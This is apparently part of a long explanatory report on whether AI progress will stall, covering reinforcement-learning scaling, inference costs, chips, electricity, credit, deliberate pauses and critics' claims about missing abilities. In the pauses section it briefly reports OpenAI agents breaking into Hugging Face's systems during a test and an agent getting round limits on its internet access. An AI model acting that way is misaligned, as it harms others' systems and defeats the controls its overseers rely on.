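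Later charts from OpenAI fit this estimate. Accuracy on a version of the same exam rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as the ratio predicts.

Despite such poor returns, scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile while it used only a tiny share of training computation. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised total training computation from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining alone. Once a developer spends as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 that would add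 little to total computation, and in a November preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold one.

He also estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less certain because it combines his ratio with a separate conversion between inference and training, which he took partly from a study of board games.

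Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data are limited. The original charts had no numbers on the computation axis, and Ord was estimating slopes from a handful of points. His preprint partly answers this with a later version of the charts, which has numbers on that axis and confirms the hundredfold range but still has very few points.

Epoch AI also objects that training methods improve. The best recipe that Khatri and colleagues tested had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though their tests used far less computation than OpenAI used for o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of total spending.

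More recent evidence is mixed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims smooth gains from more reinforcement learning, including on tasks outside the training set. But accuracy on the training tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, as Ord assumed, and the post leaves the steepness of the slope unclear. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic a year after Ord's essay suggests that either reinforcement learning kept producing gains with little compute for longer than he expected, or something else replaced those gains.

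### A ceiling that developers can raise

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning scales. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of correct attempts on problems held out from training, R₀ is its starting value and C is the computation spent. A is the ceiling on R, M is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a developer gets half of the gain at M, 80% at twice M and 94% at four times M, which leaves only 6% to gain from any further computation.

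The curve predicted results well. In the longest run, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly forecast accuracy at 100,000. They also compared training recipes and estimated a ceiling of 0.61 for the best one.

That ceiling applies to one model, trained repeatedly on one set of problems by one method. Computing the model's final layer more precisely raised an earlier recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the error margin of 0.02. Increasing the limit on each attempt from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens also raised the ceiling, as did training on more problems at a time. A larger model overtook the small one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Some flattening is also inevitable on any fixed set of problems because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but developers can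 add harder problems.

The result for the larger model suggests that reinforcement learning works best as a complement to pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found something similar in small models trained on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining did better after training on worked solutions, the step before reinforcement learning. If pretraining stopped improving, reinforcement learning would probably become somewhat less effective.

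It is also hard to tell how near a ceiling is. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve, which levels off, and a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of computation to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two fits were often almost identical. By step 350, the run on mathematics alone had stayed closer to the line, while the run on mathematics and code had flattened. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

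### New ability or better reliability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model any new ability. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k with a large k therefore shows which problems a model can solve at all, even if it rarely does.

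Researchers compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese Qwen family on competition mathematics problems not used in training.

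| Reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Lucky guesses could inflate the last column, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. They checked the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in one set of school mathematics, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They suggest that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's range because it learns only from solutions the model already produces, and there are so many possible sequences of tokens that the model will rarely find a new approach by chance. A model trained to imitate a stronger one did solve a wider range of problems.

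The published replies dispute how general this result is. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and concludes that the training promotes correct reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order can take a model beyond its original range. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result.

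Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved. The same training lowered that rate on the 2024 AIME problems. They also sorted solutions to 240 questions by approach. The trained model used fewer approaches per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), yet 12.7% of its solutions used an approach that the base model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question.

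Sixteen attempts is a small sample, though. If the base model used an approach in 5% of attempts, there would be a 44% chance that none of the 16 used it. So the finding is good evidence that training can make a rare approach common, but weaker evidence that it can create a new one. In Cheng and colleagues' own mathematical model, wider and narrower coverage both result from changes in how often a model uses strategies it already has.

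Even if Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning can still improve models a lot. After 450 steps, the model in the table solved 28% of problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% given enough tries. Training could therefore more than double single-attempt accuracy without enabling the model to solve any problem the base model can't. That would help anyone who wants one good answer and can't pick it out of 256 attempts. But these gains would eventually run out, and the model would then need better pretraining or a stronger model to imitate to solve a wider range of problems.

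### Work that a program cannot mark

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists signals that a program can supply, including correct answers, passed software tests, valid proofs and scores from a simulator. Developers can collect millions of these signals quickly and cheaply. Most office work has no comparable signal. A program can check whether a spreadsheet adds up, but it can't easily check whether a business plan is sensible or a legal strategy is wise. It may take years to find out whether research judgement is good, and METR's staff found models weak at it when they asked the models to design new evaluations.

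This matters more because developers can't count on gains in checkable work, such as mathematics, to carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

The older solution is to have people compare answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. This works for anything people can judge, but the judgements are slow to collect, and a model trained heavily on the predicted rewards can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Developers can also pay experts for better training data. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to improve Muse Spark's answers about health, which shows that the approach is feasible but can take a lot of labour for a single field.

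Researchers are looking for rewards that need neither a verifier nor a rating for each answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses expert demonstrations to teach models to reason. This is promising for office work, because companies already have many finished reports, contracts and plans. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on checkable tasks a "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning, which requires no labelled answers. Well-organised reasoning can still reach a wrong conclusion, so this reward measures the quality of work less directly than a test does. Neither proposal is yet evidence that reinforcement learning can improve models' judgement as much as it has improved their mathematics.

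### Price per token and price per task

The price of a task is the number of tokens the model uses times the price per token. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the model uses 30 times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much. Changes of this size have happened. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Ord found that Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and that most of its improvement came from the extra tokens.

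Ord thinks this changes the economics of AI progress. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for long reasoning every time a user asks a question. If further gains come mainly from longer reasoning, each one raises running costs.

Epoch AI replies that such costs don't stay high. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score, though the cost fell only about threefold because its tokens were more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in other work.

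*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) supports both Ord and Epoch AI. It uses historical prices for running benchmarks and finds that the price of achieving a given score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores was possible only with more expensive models. Ord describes the cost of being first to reach a new capability, while Epoch AI describes the cost of the same capability a year or two later.

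Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% on a benchmark takes 100 times the inference compute. If costs keep falling by a factor of five to ten each year, a developer could offer that improvement at the original price per task after roughly two to three years. Longer reasoning can therefore keep improving the performance people can afford, but only as fast as costs fall, and a developer that wants to offer the gain sooner has to charge more.

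The cost of using AI can also rise because the tasks are larger. A $200 charge would be far too much for a short question but cheap for a week of skilled work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more computation partly because people now give them bigger tasks, and concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable growth in inference.

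Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning during reinforcement learning. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by lengthening its solutions. If chips are scarce, savings like these may not reach people who want the best model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will push up the price of frontier models, that everyday users will move to smaller ones, and that these smaller models will soon match today's frontier.

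## Chips, electricity, money and decisions to pause

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning all run on the same kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 analysis, found that the computation used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. AI could grow that fast because it started out using a small share of the world's chips, electricity and capital, and had room to take more. Once its share is large, its use can grow only about as fast as the supply. Chip factories and power grids do not quadruple in a year, so on this argument the growth of computation has to slow, and AI progress with it.

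### The arithmetic of 2.4-fold growth

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would rise from $1 billion to about $80 billion in five years (2.4^5 ≈ 80) and to $6.3 trillion in ten, about 22 times what the United States invested in AI in 2025. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 2.0 to 2.9, so the five-year figure could be anywhere from $32 billion to $205 billion. They expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. Their estimates include only the part of the chips' working life that each run used up, but a developer that buys its own chips needs far more money in advance.

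Total spending on computing, which includes serving users, is rising faster still. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. After another year and a half of fourfold growth, Anthropic alone would be spending more than total US investment in AI in 2025, so this pace can't last much longer even if the technology keeps improving.

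Computation would still grow if budgets stopped rising, because chips get better. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts this gain at about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, computation would double every two years instead of every six months.

### What looked possible in 2024

Epoch AI considered four limits on how large a training run could be in 2030. The table compares the largest run each limit would allow with GPT-4's training, which probably took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations.

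| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 500 to 15,000 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million (H100 equivalents) | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Time needed for steps that must run in order | | 150,000 to 5 million |

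The limit in the last row exists because training has to finish one update to the model before it starts the next, so extra chips eventually stop making it faster. Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible, about as large a step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expected electricity to run short first and chips second. Epoch AI was estimating what was technically possible, not whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

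### Chips and memory

Growth at the largest sites has roughly kept up with that projection. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Training runs had also been getting about 20% longer each year. If they still are, the largest run that fits in one data centre has grown about 3.9-fold a year, close to the old trend. Companies rarely publish the size of their runs, so outsiders can't tell how much of this capacity they have used.

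The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a developer whose computation grows fourfold a year has to increase its share of the total 1.6-fold each year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computation in 2025. If all three increased their use fourfold a year, they would need the world's entire supply by about 2028, but they have to compete for chips with Google, Meta and other buyers.

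Chip manufacturers could speed up production. In 2024 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor in one unit. Epoch AI's central estimate was that both would expand enough by 2030 to allow training on the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. That was twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. If these shipments grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 78 million H100 equivalents a quarter by late 2030. The 2024 estimate does not look too high so far, though it depends on four more years of growth at that pace.

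Training also competes with paying users for chips, but newer hardware eases this a little. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Electricity and local opposition

To estimate how much power a 2030 training run would need, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with an installed capacity of 27 megawatts. If the trend continues, a 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would halve the power needed, and the run would last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts.

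Later estimates are similar or higher. In a study with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI expected the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each. All US AI data centres together had a capacity of about 5 gigawatts when the study came out, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. In April 2025, Epoch AI also projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

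The United States produces enough electricity in total for a 6-gigawatt training run, which would take a little over 1% of the 477 gigawatts its power stations averaged in 2023. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. Energy made up 2% to 6% of training costs in Cottier and colleagues' estimates, so doubling its price would make a run at most 6% more expensive.

The hard part is getting that much power to one place in time. The most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build. Connecting a data centre directly to an existing station can also cause disputes. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities objected that the arrangement would let it avoid the shared costs of the grid. Developers can split a training run between distant sites, or pay for new gas or solar plants, which Epoch AI thought could be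 built within three to five years. It expected the power infrastructure to cost about 40% as much as the chips, which is expensive but affordable for a company that can buy the chips.

Local voters can also block a site. In November 2026, Constantin reports, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such measures probably reach the ballot mainly where opponents are already organised, so the result doesn't show that nearly every community would refuse. A developer can build elsewhere, but moving takes time, and on the current trend the record for the largest data centre would more than triple during a one-year delay.

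### Borrowing and credit

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that growth in computation, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to 2030. It listed tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in investors' mood among the most credible causes of a slowdown. By late 2026, signals from the bond market were mixed.

*Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that companies issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. The largest cloud companies issued $279 billion of it, over two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025. Lenders were still willing to lend, but they charged some borrowers much more. Over three months the credit spread, the extra interest that compensates lenders for the risk of default, rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI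 chips, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. CoreWeave's increase would add almost $56 million a year to the cost of a new $1 billion loan. The article gives no source for these figures, so they are weaker evidence than a company's accounts.

The newspaper also says bond investors increasingly distinguish between companies with steady cash flow and those that rely on outside finance. Tighter credit would therefore slow heavy borrowers before companies such as Google, which can pay for much of its building from profits. AI developers still depend on investors. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Világgazdaság, and only 27% of that went on serving paid use. OpenAI's cash outflow could reach $45 billion for the year. Credit can also become scarce much faster than electricity, since lenders can change their minds in weeks.

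### How much would slower computing slow capability?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model to answer this. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends on its training computation C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use computation. If E is the computation spent on experiments, algorithms improve at the rate:

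dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in computation therefore does damage twice, because it slows both the training runs and the research that makes training more efficient. If developers also keep the split between training and experiments constant, the result is:

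growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computation

In OpenAI's figures for 2018 to 2025, computation and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, which makes the constant c about 1. The rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold growth, and time horizons would then take twice as long to double. If budgets froze and only the 1.4-fold annual gain from hardware remained, time horizons would double about every two years, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

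Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029, but with the slowdown they would reach it in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after growth has slowed.

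The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. Time horizon rose with computation in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The fit improved once they accounted for Meta having trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text. They estimated many of the time horizons from benchmark scores and do not consider the test decisive.

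The most doubtful assumption is that computation alone limits research, so that more or better researchers would not speed it up. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. METR's finding that AI use explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that assumption. Whitfill and colleagues show that adding human researchers to the model changes little if growth in their numbers slows along with growth in computation. The dates also depend on OpenAI's 2025 projections, so the delay would shrink if the company's computation kept growing quickly for longer than projected.

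Toby Ord expects a slowdown at about the same time but for a different reason. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He explained there in February 2026 that developers still had some room to scale up reinforcement learning cheaply. He also thought that spending more on inference could keep raising METR's time horizons, because the measure largely ignores cost. His forecast assumes that developers will use up this room by about 2027 and that no equally cheap way of improving models will replace it. As of December 2026, it is too early to check the forecast.

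### Can better algorithms make up the difference?

The LessWrong post replies that better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective every year. With hardware also improving 1.4-fold a year, a developer would get 4.2 times as much effective computation each year, or ten times as much every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. On these figures, holding that share constant would slow progress but come nowhere near stopping it.

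The weak point is the threefold gain, because researchers measured such gains while computation was growing quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where such gains came from. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without specific improvements and measured how much extra computation each model needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. From other published work, they estimated that the improvements they had not tested contributed less than a further factor of ten.

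Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The researchers compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the computing budgets of 2017, the estimated gap was about 77-fold. The transformer's advantage grew as developers used more computation, even without any new discovery. The switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text also helped more at larger scales. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

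A gain of 22,000-fold over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year. The gains available at small scale total less than 100-fold over the same period, or at most 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms improved at only that rate once computing budgets stopped growing, a rough calculation suggests that effective computation would rise tenfold about every three years, instead of every 1.6.

This is probably too pessimistic for frontier developers. They already have enormous computing budgets, and a new design as good as the transformer would give them a large one-off gain even if those budgets stopped growing. The evidence is also indirect, since the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and the 88% figure extrapolates far beyond that size. The experiments covered only pretraining, so they don't show how far improvements in reinforcement learning depend on scale.

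*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while a developer has enough training computation to exploit them. Even a sudden leap in algorithms would then bring a limited gain until developers acquired more chips. The real effect probably lies between this case and the LessWrong post's steady threefold gain, so better algorithms would offset part of a computing slowdown but probably not all of it.

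### Slowing down on purpose

A shortage of chips, power or credit would force developers to slow down, but they can also choose to, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

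In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer that developers had to slow down to let safety work catch up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic's existing models remain available.

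A pause like this is not evidence of a technical limit, which would show up as a disappointing result from a completed run. Amodei's stated reason for slowing down is that capabilities are improving too quickly. The six-week delay is also short, about a fifth of the seven months it takes time horizons to double.

A sceptic could answer that a company short of money or ideas might also describe a delay as caution. Outsiders can't check the original schedule, as the critical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also has a commercial motive, since Világgazdaság notes that slower development could improve its finances. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that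 the company probably did postpone something. A shortage of money or ideas is also an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by listing its shares and METR found that its progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Longer pauses could still produce a real stall. Amodei wants governments to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If a law like that held back the best systems for years, a chart of their capabilities would flatten as it would if the method had stopped working. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare capability with the computation used. If the method is failing, a training run of a given size improves the model less than past results predict. Developers who lack chips, money or permission do fewer or smaller runs, but each still works as well as expected for its size.

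## Abilities that language models are said to lack

Even with unlimited chips and money, developers would not reach AGI if their method could not produce some ability that AGI requires. This argument is separate from the case for a stall, and it runs as follows:

1. AGI requires a certain ability.
2. Language models lack that ability.
3. More of the same training will not supply it.
4. Therefore more of the same training will not produce AGI.

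Most tests address premise 2. A model that fails a test this year may pass it next year, so a failure is weak evidence for premise 3 unless scores stay flat while developers use much more computation. Critics also disagree about which ability is missing.

### Five proposed gaps

LeCun thinks language models lack a model of the physical world. In his view, text describes the world in too little detail for a system to learn how objects behave or what its own actions would cause. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), hides part of a video from a neural network and trains the network to predict an abstract summary of the hidden part. Because the network doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would develop such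 "world models".

Physical work in unfamiliar places would test his claim. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This is useful work, but a factory line is a controlled setting, so the result doesn't show that the same system could work in a stranger's kitchen.

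Marcus, who predicted in 2022 that AI progress would hit a wall, has argued since his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks don't reliably learn abstract rules. For example, a network trained to add short numbers may fail on longer ones, while someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules or programs. Researchers can test whether a network has learned a rule by giving it larger problems that follow the same rule.

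François Chollet, a former Google researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this measure, passing a law exam after training on millions of legal documents is poor evidence of intelligence. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeats Chollet's older complaint that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because money went into language models at the expense of other methods. Chollet also built the ARC-AGI series, the best-known test of his claim.

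Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stressed in 2025 that models don't learn continually from experience. A trained model can use text from the current session, but its parameters stay the same from one session to the next. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student notes on what went wrong. The notes would help a little, but nobody would learn to play that way. METR's time horizons largely don't measure this ability, because the people they compare models with are close to new hires. A fairer test would be to give a model one job for six months and see whether it improves from feedback as a person does.

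In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less impressive career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours. Training on narrow tasks can raise a model's scores on similar tests without giving it the broader judgement we would expect of a person with those scores. The uneven carry-over from mathematics training that Cheng and colleagues measured fits this description, though they studied fairly small models.

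These gaps overlap. A system that generalised as well as people do would probably also learn new tasks from few examples and apply a rule to longer cases. One advance might therefore close several gaps, so they should not be counted as five separate obstacles.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025 researchers at Apple ran a test close to the one Marcus's argument calls for. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone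 else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and every model fell to almost zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving a model the full solution algorithm made little difference, which is surprising because following an algorithm should be easier than finding one.

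The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Anthropic's model Claude Opus largely wrote. It made two strong points. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list a full solution for more than 12 or 13 disks. And River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet Apple had scored the models as failing those versions. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran too few trials to support firm statistical conclusions.

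Apple's researchers dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the towers above 12 disks from a revised version, but the models' accuracy still collapsed. The models mostly failed River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs, though three pairs need only 11 moves. On the eight-disk tower, they typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves required. Lawsen had conceded that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggested that models choose to stop early to avoid very long answers. Stopping early can explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move at step 40.

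Independent tests support parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Yet it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so length alone was a poor guide to difficulty. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), letting a model see the result of each move before choosing the next didn't delay the collapse either.

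*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that the collapse happens because small random errors accumulate. It reproduced the collapse on a ten-disk tower with shuffled disk labels, which ruled out memorised solutions, and found that accuracy fell along the curve expected from such errors. Apple's team had argued against a related explanation by showing that the collapse persisted when DeepSeek-R1 always picked its most probable token, which removed the randomness of sampling. The two results are compatible because a model can still make small errors under that setting.

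If small errors are the problem, checking each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the puzzle into tiny steps and has several copies of a model vote on each. It completed a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system's designers had to supply the way of dividing the task, so this doesn't show that a model would have thought of it. But it suggests that Apple's result has more to do with unreliable execution than with an inability to follow the rule. That unreliability supports Marcus's claim about the models of 2025, but it is much weaker evidence that the weakness is permanent.

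### What an ARC-AGI task is

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, shows the solver a few pairs of small coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by moving each object down until it hits something. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

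ARC-AGI-2, introduced in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in each task, and people need about five minutes for each. The table shows how scores changed, but the comparison is rough because the contest entries ran under tight computing limits and on separate sets of private tasks.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
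| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2024 | Best system | about 34% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | MindsAI, top contest score | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, with heavy computation | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | OpenAI's o1-pro | 1% |
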